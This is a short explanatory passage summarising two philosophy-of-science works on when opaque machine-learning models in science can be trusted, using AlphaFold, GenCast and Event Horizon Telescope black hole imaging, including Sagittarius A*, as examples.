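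Until then, people can look for reasons to expect a system to stay reliable on new cases. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, proposes judging networks such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GenCast by what scientists know about the phenomenon they model, rather than only by how the new data compare with the training data. For example, a new protein obeys the same physics as those in the training data, whereas a new hospital may label X-rays differently.

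*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) recommends using opaque methods only where other methods provide an independent check. Its example is the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together produce images of black holes. The telescopes leave large gaps in the data, so many different images would fit, and algorithms have to fill in what is missing. Analysis is slow; an image published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed this up, and astronomers could compare its images with those from existing methods. With such checks in place, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the neural networks explainable.

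They are more worried about Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers interpret their observations of it using simulations of hot gas in strong gravity, but don't fully understand why these simulations succeed in some respects and fail in others. A network trained on the simulations could reproduce them perfectly and still be wrong about the black hole. A faithful explanation of the network would describe what it had learned from the simulations, including their mistakes.
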